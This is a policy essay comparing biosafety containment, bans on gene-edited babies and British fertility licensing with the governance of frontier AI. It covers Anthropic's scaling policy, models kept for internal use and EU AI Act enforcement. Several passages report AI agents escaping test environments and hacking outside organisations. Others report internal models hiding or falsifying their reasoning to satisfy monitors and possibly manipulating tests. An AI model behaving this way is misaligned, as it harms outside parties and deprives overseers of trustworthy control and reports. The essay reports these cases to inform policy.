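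Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) could not be based on the kind of knowledge behind the biosafety scale. The highest biosafety levels apply to particular microbes that scientists have already studied, whereas ASL-4 was for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic compared the task to "building the airplane while flying it". No outside body played NIH's role either. The company wrote the levels, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

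AI also had no equivalent of the crippled host. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training may hide an ability without removing it. Anthropic allowed for this by counting a model as ASL-3 if further work costing less than 1% of the model's training cost could bring out the dangerous ability.

The idea spread quickly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on those frameworks.

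Anthropic's own scheme, meanwhile, became less like the biosafety levels. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the main steps. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began to require a broader case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, because dangerous abilities did not appear in neat groups. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. By July 2026 it used the levels only to describe safeguards already in place. For more capable models it now focuses on what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, because it found lists of required controls "overly rigid". It also publishes risk reports on its models every three to six months.

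Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: the highest standards would be very hard for the company to meet alone, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

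The biologists at Falmouth did not have that problem because K-12 was the same strain in 1977 as in 1974, so every experiment added to what they knew about an organism still in use. NIH could relax specific rules because researchers had answered specific questions. Anthropic still lacked such answers and made its rules less specific for that reason, although it says it applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt.

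GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. That is a reasonable defence of the company's candour, but the case also shows that a voluntary policy is much weaker than a grant condition, because a university could not rewrite NIH's guidelines when they became inconvenient.

### Models that stay inside the company

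Containment matters more for AI now that the most powerful models are not on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, or whether to train new ones at all.

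Keeping a model in-house differs from moving a microbe to a P4 laboratory because companies put their internal models to work. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. A company spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

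In the summer of 2026 both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. The European Commission's AI Office, which had gained powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August, asked them for information. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In its first requests to leading developers, the office asks, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. An inspector would ask much the same about a P3 or P4 laboratory.

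Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Officially, it says only that it is still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

### The argument over the research exemption

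The Commission may find that the AI Act does not cover the two incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the exemption applies.

The opposing argument depends on what counts as putting a system into service. The Act's definition includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, so a developer could lose the exemption without selling anything. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act does not distinguish between internal and external systems once they are in use. A separate exemption covers systems that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", but the paper describes this exemption as narrow. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, adds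 that the Act may apply even to a system running outside the EU if staff in the EU use its output.

Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg about another route. The Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate and limit the dangers, and an escape could count as a breach of that duty even if it happened during internal research.

The first argument is fairly strong for a model that employees in Europe use every day, but weak for a model still being tested. The escapes occurred during testing, when the developer knows least about what the model can do. By contrast, Europe's contained-use rules for microbes apply from the first experiment. Lawmakers and legal experts have therefore begun to discuss whether to extend the AI Act to the testing phase, as MLex (2026) reported in September.

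The gap extends beyond Europe. Kwon and Casper (2026) compared frontier AI rules that governments had enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that they vary widely on internal use, with some covering only external release. California goes further than most by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers do not need the state's consent for that use, however, whereas a European laboratory needs official consent for its riskiest work with microbes.

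### Why a model is harder to contain than a microbe

A biologist in 1976 typically added one foreign gene or less to a bacterium, increasing its DNA by under a thousandth, and used a strain that others had studied for decades. NIH could therefore assign a containment level before the experiment began. Training a frontier model produces a whole new system, and its developer discovers many of its abilities only by testing it afterwards. If the model is dangerous, it already exists by the time the developer finds out.

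Test results are also less trustworthy for AI than for weakened bacteria, which survive no better when nobody is watching. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

Biologists also did not know how dangerous their new organisms would be. They started with strict containment and relaxed it as they learned more. AI developers could do the same by keeping each new model in an isolated system until tests justified giving it more access. This is difficult partly because isolation makes a model less useful. Bacteria in a P4 cabinet still yield the DNA a biologist wants to study, but a model without access to the internet or the company's code cannot do much of the work that makes it valuable.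 A developer that isolates its models also falls behind rivals that do not.

A more modest rule, modelled on NIH's 10-litre limit, could increase the duties with the scale of use. Anthropic already has something similar. Its risk reports must cover every internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any other internal model that it judges to pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. NIH required approval before a laboratory scaled up, whereas Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that a model already in internal use poses such risks.

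## Has the bar on gene-edited babies held, and what does it say about banning superintelligence?

Many governments forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. This goes further than laboratory rules, which let risky work continue under containment. Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence cite the bar on gene-edited babies, and the similar one on human cloning, as evidence that the world can decide not to build something.

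### A patchwork of rules

The only binding treaty on the subject is the Oviedo Convention, opened for signature in 1997 by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of descendants. About 30 countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany never signed, but their own laws forbid creating gene-edited babies.

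National rules cover much more of the world. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, surveyed 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society reports in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* that 70 countries prohibit using edited embryos for a pregnancy, five more prohibit it with possible exceptions, and none expressly permits it. The other 31 have no clear position or no policy. Countries agree much less on laboratory research with embryos that never reach a womb. Twenty-three prohibit it, 11 permit it and most have no rule.

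The center, an advocacy group whose staff helped write the survey, concludes that a global agreement could be within reach. But the survey counted guidelines and codes as well as laws, so a country can be among the 70 without any penalty for violators.

The United States blocks gene-edited babies through a condition in its budget. Since December 2015, Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money considering any application for a clinical trial that involves an embryo with a deliberate heritable change. Nobody may run such a trial without the FDA's clearance, so the condition works as a ban, but it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. A separate budget rule bars federal funding for research that destroys embryos. Privately funded laboratories in many states can still edit embryos, as long as they do not try to start a pregnancy.

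### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui returned to China from Stanford in 2012 to run a university laboratory in Shenzhen, and founded a DNA-sequencing company. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reconstructs what followed. In March 2017 he applied for a hospital's ethical approval, predicting that the work would be the greatest achievement since IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, edited their embryos to disable the CCR5 gene, and had doctors place embryos in the womb.

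The couples could have had healthy children without the edit, because sperm washing, a standard procedure, already keeps the father's virus from reaching the embryo. The edit was supposed to protect the children from infection later in life, but by He's own account, one of the twin girls still had a working copy of the CCR5 gene and so would not be protected. Disabling CCR5 may also make some other infections more dangerous, including influenza and West Nile virus.

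Chinese rules already forbade the experiment. Guidelines from 2003 banned using edited embryos for reproduction, and other regulations required ethical review and barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. According to Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019), provincial investigators found that He Jiankui had used a fake ethics certificate and had sent other people to take blood tests in the volunteers' place. The Chinese news site Sixth Tone reported that the court later found that the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know about the editing.

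But the 2003 guidelines set no specific criminal penalty. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) explain in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that the court instead convicted He under the criminal law against practising medicine without a licence. On 30 December 2019 it sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) adds that two colleagues also received prison sentences, one suspended, and confirms that a second woman had given birth to a third edited baby.

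China closed the gap in 2020, when it added an article on genome and embryo research to its civil code and made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the worst cases. It also set up a national ethics committee and tightened ethical review. Zou and colleagues still see weaknesses: several agencies share responsibility without a clear leader, and the government has not revised its main rules for fertility clinics since 2001.

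### Sixty people who knew

The experiment was less secret than the forged papers suggest. Ryan Ferrell, whom He had hired to handle publicity, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew or suspected what was happening before the news broke. Many of them disapproved. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He's company, warned He that he was risking the child's health, but on hearing of the pregnancy wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent more than half an hour telling He why the plan was wrong and assumed he had talked him out of it, but the trial was already well under way.

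None of these conversations stopped the experiment. Kofler (2019) notes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that scientists defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure what He Jiankui intended. They also had no obvious place to report him, so Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) propose an international one in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*.

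The news came out because He Jiankui had entered the trial in an official Chinese registry, where a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found it in November 2018, when the twins were a month old. He had meant to announce the births later, alongside a scientific paper, because he wanted recognition. Someone who wanted only to sell edited babies to rich clients would have had no reason to register the trial.

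### A moratorium or a list of criteria?

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. They included Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and two pioneers of CRISPR. Under their proposal, governments would promise not to allow the practice for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it first gave public notice, consulted other countries, showed openly that the use was justified and established that its society broadly supported it. Laboratory research could continue, and so could treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells.

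*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports that nearly everyone on both sides thought edited babies were too risky for now. Paul Berg, an organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference, signed the call for a moratorium, but David Baltimore, another organiser, opposed it and called such a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist in London, said that national laws already amounted to a ban and worried that a formal moratorium would cost researchers their funding. Lander agreed that something like a moratorium existed, but wanted countries to settle how they would decide what came next. The pledge would be voluntary, and he expected "international opprobrium" to enforce it.

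The national science academies preferred to write criteria for a careful path to the clinic. A 2017 report from the American academies concluded that trials might be permissible under strict conditions. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), from the National Academies and the Royal Society, described such a path in detail and called for national and international oversight before anyone took it. But an ambitious scientist may judge for himself whether he has met such criteria. When the bioethicist Alta Charo asked He Jiankui in Hong Kong about the published principles, he answered, "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria."

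The historian Ben Hurlbut thinks the 2017 report helped encourage He Jiankui because it did not draw a clear enough line. Those who wrote it reply that He Jiankui ignored their conditions, and Charo doubts that a moratorium would have stopped him. Sarah Norcross, who runs a British fertility and genetics charity, makes the same point in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans*, saying that he acted in secret and against a clear consensus.

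Charo and Norcross are probably right about He Jiankui, since a man who uses forged documents is unlikely to obey a pledge. But a clear moratorium might have had more effect on the people around him. It is easier to report a colleague for breaking an explicit ban than for misjudging criteria that their drafters called "necessarily vague".

Governments did not adopt Lander's framework, and none has approved a trial under the academies' criteria. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that either a moratorium or ordinary law can achieve its aims. They would rather build a consensus among the people who do the work and revise it as the science changes. In 2021 the main society of stem-cell researchers softened its language on edited babies, moving them from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted". South Africa issued a guideline that seemed to leave room for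 them, then withdrew it.

Baltimore and Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist, helped to organise the international summits on genome editing, which began in 2015, and they assess the summits' record in Jamieson and colleagues' volume. The first summit's statement said it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. This gave the organisers a published standard by which to judge He Jiankui's work at once, but the statement had not stopped him, and the organisers had no means of monitoring laboratories around the world. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge knew of no later attempt when they wrote, but were reluctant to credit the summits' statements for that.

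### New money and a better tool

Pressure on the bar has grown since then. In May 2025 three groups representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium. *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, 2025) argues that the tools will not be safe for at least a decade and that no compelling medical need justifies the risk. The groups want stronger laws, and they also want to deny rule-breakers academic rewards, money, equipment and materials.

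These bodies have an interest in the outcome because their members edit cells whose changes patients do not pass on, and a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in that work too. In November 2025 they repeated their position after news reports about companies that wanted to make embryo editing normal, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). One such company, Preventive in San Francisco, had raised about $30 million to study whether the method can be made safe. Its backers include Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, also works on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease.

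Then the technology improved. Ordinary CRISPR cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause the loss of a chromosome. Base editing chemically changes one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands. On 1 June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported using it on human embryos, and Moran writes in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that it avoided the chromosome damage. Gefen (2026) notes in *Scientists edited DNA in human embryos* that the researchers never intended the embryos for a pregnancy.

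The Columbia team therefore did not breach the bar, but its work weakened one of the practical reasons for observing it. Wang (2026) reports in *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* that the law professor Hank Greely worries wealthy people may now try base editing on their own embryos. Some scientists welcomed the work as a step towards correcting mutations that cause disease.

### Cloning, and the treaty that never came

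Human reproductive cloning offers a longer record. To clone an animal, a biologist replaces the nucleus of an egg, which holds most of its DNA, with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied, then grows the egg into an embryo. Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had made Dolly the sheep this way, the only lamb from 277 attempts. Many countries soon banned cloning people, and in 1998 the Council of Europe added a binding protocol against it to the Oviedo Convention.

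France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning babies at the United Nations in 2001. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but they could not agree on what else to forbid. The United States, Costa Rica and their allies also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, but Britain, Belgium and others refused to give it up. In November 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

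Even so, nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. The bar has lasted almost 30 years without a worldwide treaty and, in the United States, without a federal law against reproductive cloning. For most of that time scientists could not clone any primate, but a team in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty is now a weaker explanation for the absence of cloned babies.

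The failure at the UN also shows the risk of adding to a popular ban, because a coalition that agrees on one prohibition may break up over another.

### Two proposals to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, closely resembles the 2015 statement on gene editing in form. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another Senate bill, quotes its demand that nobody develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports the attempt. The statement calls this a "prohibition", but it is really a moratorium with no set end date, because it includes conditions for lifting the halt.

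The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, outlines its terms.

| | Call for a moratorium on edited babies, 2019 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
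| What stops | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Development of superintelligence | Development and use of superintelligence, and for a time the development of advanced AI |
| Until when | About five years, after which each country decides | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | For superintelligence, permanently; for other advanced AI, until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place |
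| Who enforces it | Other countries, by their disapproval | Not specified | The new agency, with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Other countries | Voluntary pledges | Not specified | The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls |

The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that OpenAI and Meta had both said they would stop development if they could not keep their systems safe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract. The bill has not become law. Its pause on advanced AI could also lose the votes of people who want only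 the ban, much as disagreement over research embryos divided governments that all opposed cloning babies.

It is also hard to define what the bill would ban. The bar on edited babies covers a clear act, placing an edited embryo in a womb, and a laboratory can later look for the edit by comparing the child's DNA with that of the parents. The bill's definition covers AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read broadly, it could include models already on sale, an objection the magazine Reason raised in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That would be closer to the bar on edited babies because it names an activity, but companies already use AI in much of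 their research, and lawmakers would have to decide how much of that use to allow.

### Can a taboo do the work?

The case for optimism is that a taboo can hold for decades without a world government or a police state. A biologist who tried to clone a person would risk losing jobs, grants and colleagues, and few have been tempted. If most people came to see superintelligence as a threat to everyone, engineers and investors might avoid building or funding it for similar reasons, and the law would only have to deal with the exceptions.

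The main objection is that people and countries lose almost nothing by keeping the taboos on cloning and embryo editing. Hardly anyone wants a clone. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by testing IVF embryos and choosing an unaffected one. A country that forbids cloned babies gives up no military or economic power to its rivals. Powerful AI, by contrast, attracts vast investment, and both the United States and China treat it as a source of national strength. It also runs on chips that have many accepted uses, and people are less likely to feel disgust at software than at a cloned child.

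Defenders of a ban reply that demand can change. Eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, was respectable in many countries before the crimes of the Nazis discredited it. The bars may also have kept demand low, since few investors will fund a product that cannot legally be sold. He Jiankui discussed a business in "genetic medical tourism", and one of his contacts spoke to several potential investors who were interested. Defenders add that a ban on superintelligence could still let companies sell less powerful AI, and that governments would at first need to control only very large concentrations of chips.

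The reply refutes the claim that commercial interest always defeats a taboo. But governments barred cloned and edited babies before anyone had built an industry around them, whereas a ban on superintelligence would come after companies had raised money by promising ever more capable models. Respectable opinion can reverse, as it did on eugenics, but that reversal took a catastrophe.

It is also unclear whether AI companies could give up superintelligence as easily as gene therapists gave up edited babies. Gene therapists can treat patients without coming any closer to making an edited baby, because implanting an embryo is a separate act. But an AI company improves its ordinary products by making its models more capable, which also brings it closer to superintelligence. The gene-therapy industry helps defend the bar because a breach would hurt its business, whereas a ban on superintelligence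 would itself hurt AI companies' business.

### One known breach in eight years

The bar on gene-edited babies has held better than He's case alone suggests. Nobody has publicly repeated the experiment since 2018, although at least one scientist wanted to. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Zou and colleagues report that he did not go ahead because the Russian authorities had not approved it. Because he wanted to proceed, his case is better evidence that the bar works than the inaction of scientists who never wanted to try.

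Eight years without a known breach is still a short record. If breaches happened at random, at a steady rate of one every two years and eight months, and all of them became public, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eight years. The record is therefore strong evidence only against rates higher than that. If half of all breaches stayed secret, the true rate could be twice as high. For much of this period the tools were also too crude for a careful doctor to want to use, so base editing and the new companies will test the bar harder than anything since 2018.

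How much a breach matters depends on the harm it can do. He's experiment seriously wronged three children by putting them at risk, but any inherited effects will spread slowly, through their descendants. A bar that allows one such case in eight years still prevents most of the harm. People who want to ban superintelligence fear that the first uncontrolled system could be a catastrophe for everyone, and its makers or a thief could copy it within hours. By their reasoning, a ban that allowed one breach in eight years would have failed. The ban would have to stop a project before it was finished, but the outside world learned of He's project only after the twins were born.

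## Could frontier AI be licensed as Britain licenses fertility clinics?

In Britain the ban on gene-edited babies is one clause in a much wider law. Parliament made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence, and listed a few things that no licence can authorise. A fertility clinic can do anything else with embryos if a regulator has approved it first. Proposals to license frontier AI would likewise require developers to get approval in advance.

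### From the first IVF birth to the 1990 Act

When Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978, Britain had almost no rules on the technique. The government set up an inquiry four years later under the philosopher Mary Warnock. In June 1984, an MP asked for a law to license every establishment that offered IVF or did research on embryos (Hansard, 1984). The minister, Kenneth Clarke, agreed that the matter was urgent but wanted to see the inquiry's report first.

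Warnock's committee reported the next month and recommended legislation and a licensing body with executive and advisory powers, as Cave (2023) describes in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*. Parliament took six more years to pass the law. Meanwhile, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists ran a voluntary licensing scheme. The licensing body that Parliament created has since survived several plans to abolish it or merge it with others.

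### What a licence covers

Britain licenses fertility clinics through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Under the UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as originally passed, the HFEA can license treatment, storage and research. Each licence names the premises and one person who must supervise the work there. Treatment licences last up to five years and research licences up to three. Each research licence covers a single project, and the HFEA must be satisfied that the project needs embryos.

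Inspectors visit the premises before the HFEA considers a new application, and normally once a year after that. They may enter at any reasonable time, watch the work and take away records. Clinics must record whom they treat, what they do and which children are born as a result.

Anyone who creates or uses an embryo without a licence faces up to two years in prison, as does anyone who knowingly gives false information to obtain a licence. The maximum is ten years for acts that no licence can authorise, such as putting a human embryo in an animal or keeping a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days.

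Parliament also kept specialists from controlling the HFEA. No one who has ever been a doctor, worked with embryos or helped to fund embryo research can be its chair or deputy. At least a third of the other members, but fewer than half, must have such a background. A member with an interest in a particular licence must declare it and normally takes no part in the decision.

A non-specialist majority suits the purpose Parliament had in mind. Progress Educational Trust's *Is the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority fit for purpose?* argues that the main official reason for regulation has been the special status of the embryo, and that protecting patients has been an additional one. Doctors have no special authority on what respect an embryo deserves. The case for licensing AI rests mostly on danger, which is harder for lay members to judge.

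### How Britain approved mitochondrial donation

Mitochondrial donation, the HFEA's most demanding case so far, shows how the system handles something new. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and often fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, a specialist moves the mother's main DNA, which sits in the nucleus, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. This can happen before fertilisation (maternal spindle transfer) or just after it, when the specialist moves both parents' nuclear DNA from one fertilised egg to another (pronuclear transfer). The child has nuclear DNA from its parents and mitochondrial DNA almost entirely from the donor.

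The 1990 Act did not allow mitochondrial donation in treatment. In 2008 Parliament amended it to let ministers propose regulations permitting such techniques. The government asked the HFEA in 2011 to examine the science, and an expert panel reviewed the evidence that year and again in 2013 and 2014. The HFEA also consulted the public. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 and the House of Lords by 280 to 48, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* (2015).

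Even then no clinic could begin. The panel still wanted results from experiments it had recommended. The HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016) reports that less than 2% of the mother's mitochondrial DNA was carried over into embryos made by pronuclear transfer. But in a few of the stem-cell lines that researchers grew from treated embryos, the carried-over DNA multiplied, sometimes until it had almost replaced the donor's. Three studies found this in one line out of eight, one out of five and three out of 18. The panel could not rule out the same thing happening in a child. It still recommended cautious use for women at high risk of passing on serious disease who had no acceptable alternative, and advised offering them tests during pregnancy and long-term follow-up for their children.

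The HFEA accepted this in December 2016 and set up two further stages. One committee decides whether a clinic has the skill and equipment, and another decides whether each patient may have the treatment. Only the Newcastle Fertility Centre has obtained a licence.

By 1 July 2025 the committee had approved 35 patients (HFEA, 2025). That month, Newcastle's doctors reported in *Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) that 22 women had begun or completed pronuclear transfer, though the HFEA puts the number at 25. Seven women had given birth to eight children, including identical twins. Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* adds that another pregnancy was under way.

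All eight children were healthy at birth, with little or no faulty mitochondrial DNA in their blood. One later developed high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, which responded to treatment, and another had a form of infant epilepsy that went away without treatment. All were developing normally. Eight children are too few to reveal an uncommon problem. Even if each child had a 30% chance of inheriting the disease, there would be about a 6% chance that all eight escaped it. The blood tests are more reassuring than the number of healthy children, because they measure faulty mitochondrial DNA, which is what the panel was worried about.

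The process was slow, taking 14 years from the first review to the published results, and not very open towards the end. *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain*, in the Center for Genetics and Society's Biopolitical Times, criticises how little the public learned before 2025. But each body handled a question suited to it. Parliament decided whether the practice was acceptable, scientists assessed the risk, and the HFEA decided who could go ahead.

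### The American alternative

The United States has no equivalent of the HFEA. Its main federal law on IVF, the *Fertility Clinic Success Rate and Certification Act of 1992*, requires clinics to report their treatments and results every year to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which publishes each clinic's success rates. Clinics that fail to report are listed as non-reporters in the annual report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Assisted Reproductive Technology Regulation and Oversight* (2026). In 2021, 48 of roughly 500 clinics either sent no data or did not approve their data for publication. Most of these clinics were small, and the CDC estimates that its system covers about 98% of treatments.

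Other rules govern parts of the process. States license doctors, the FDA requires checks on donated eggs and sperm for infectious disease, and two private organisations accredit embryo laboratories. Professional societies issue guidelines on good practice. The ban on federal funding for research that destroys embryos gives no agency power over private clinics. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's *Oversight of IVF in the US* lists many of these controls. American IVF is subject to many rules, but no public body decides whether a clinic may open or which new techniques it may offer.

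Twin births are the easiest result to compare, because carrying more than one baby is the main avoidable danger of IVF. It usually happens because doctors place several embryos in the womb to raise the chance of a pregnancy. In Britain, multiple births fell from about 28% of IVF births in the early 1990s to 6% in 2019, against an HFEA target of 10%. The rate was 3.4% in 2023, according to HFEA figures reported in Fertility Network UK's *Around one child in every classroom is now born from IVF*. American clinics started later but achieved a similar result. Single babies made up 80% of those born through IVF in 2015 and almost 96% in 2022, according to Contemporary OB/GYN (2024), and KevinMD's *How to read IVF success rates before choosing a clinic* (2026) gives more than 97% for 2024.

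These figures cannot isolate the effect of a licence, because the two countries may count differently and better laboratory methods helped both. But they suggest that a regulator with a target can bring change sooner, and that a profession with guidelines and published results can eventually make the change without a regulator. IVF also kept growing under licensing, with British clinics carrying out 6,700 cycles in 1991 and more than 69,000 in 2019.

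The American system is also weaker because it depends on a small staff. In April 2025 the Trump administration cut the six-person CDC team that collected the data, according to Axios' *As Trump administration champions IVF, it cuts key CDC staff* (2025). Congress later told the CDC to restore the team's work, but by November 2026 the agency had not published its annual report for 2022. The newest national figures, 100,158 babies from 449,772 treatment cycles in 2024, came from the clinics' own professional society.

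The American system also has no body that can permit a controversial technique under strict conditions. The budget rule that stops the FDA from considering trials of gene-edited embryos applies to mitochondrial donation too. That treatment, which Britain allows case by case, is therefore unavailable in the United States, even though ordinary IVF faces fewer controls there than in Britain.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

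Most proposals to license AI take the FDA as their model. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for FDA-style regulation of AI systems before large-scale release. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine what this would involve. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. Amodei's 2026 plan for a government veto comes close to this kind of system.

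The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A company tests more thoroughly because the regulator sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself. A drug company also has a reason to behave well because it expects to bring later products to the same regulator.

Drug approval works partly because the regulator knows exactly what it is approving. Every patient takes the same molecule, so doctors can pool results from thousands of people. An AI developer can alter a model after approval by training it further, and a customer can connect it to software that gives it new abilities. It is unclear how much has to change before the result counts as a new product. An abandoned drug also usually goes unused, whereas a thief could copy and use an abandoned model.

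Measuring the danger is harder still. Drug regulators know from long experience to look for liver damage, and they have standard ways to estimate its probability. Nobody has comparable statistics on AI catastrophes. Developers use red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but testers tend to look for failures they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not allow for a large enough fall in house prices.

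Even in medicine, a company may win approval and then not finish the follow-up studies it promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of 85 such promises for drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the follow-up studies.

### Where approval could work

The same analysis identifies conditions that would make frontier AI easier to license. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers approval more feasible when there are fewer producers. Training also needs so much computing power that data-centre owners could notice an unreported project. Cheaper training methods, or laboratories in countries with laxer rules, would weaken both advantages.

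British fertility law suggests a way around part of the problem of defining the product. The HFEA licenses an activity at a named place, under a named person. An AI regulator could likewise license a company to do very large training runs in particular data centres, with a named executive responsible for the runs and inspectors allowed to enter the sites. The licence would continue to apply as the model changed, and would cover models the company kept for its own use. Carpenter and Ezell similarly ask whether approval should extend to large training runs or to the operation of data centres.

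A site licence would not show whether the next model is safe. For mitochondrial donation, the expert panel could name the most likely failure and ask researchers to measure it. An AI regulator would often have to decide without such a measurement. A site licence also becomes much less effective once a company publishes the weights, because others can then run the model on premises that no inspector visits.

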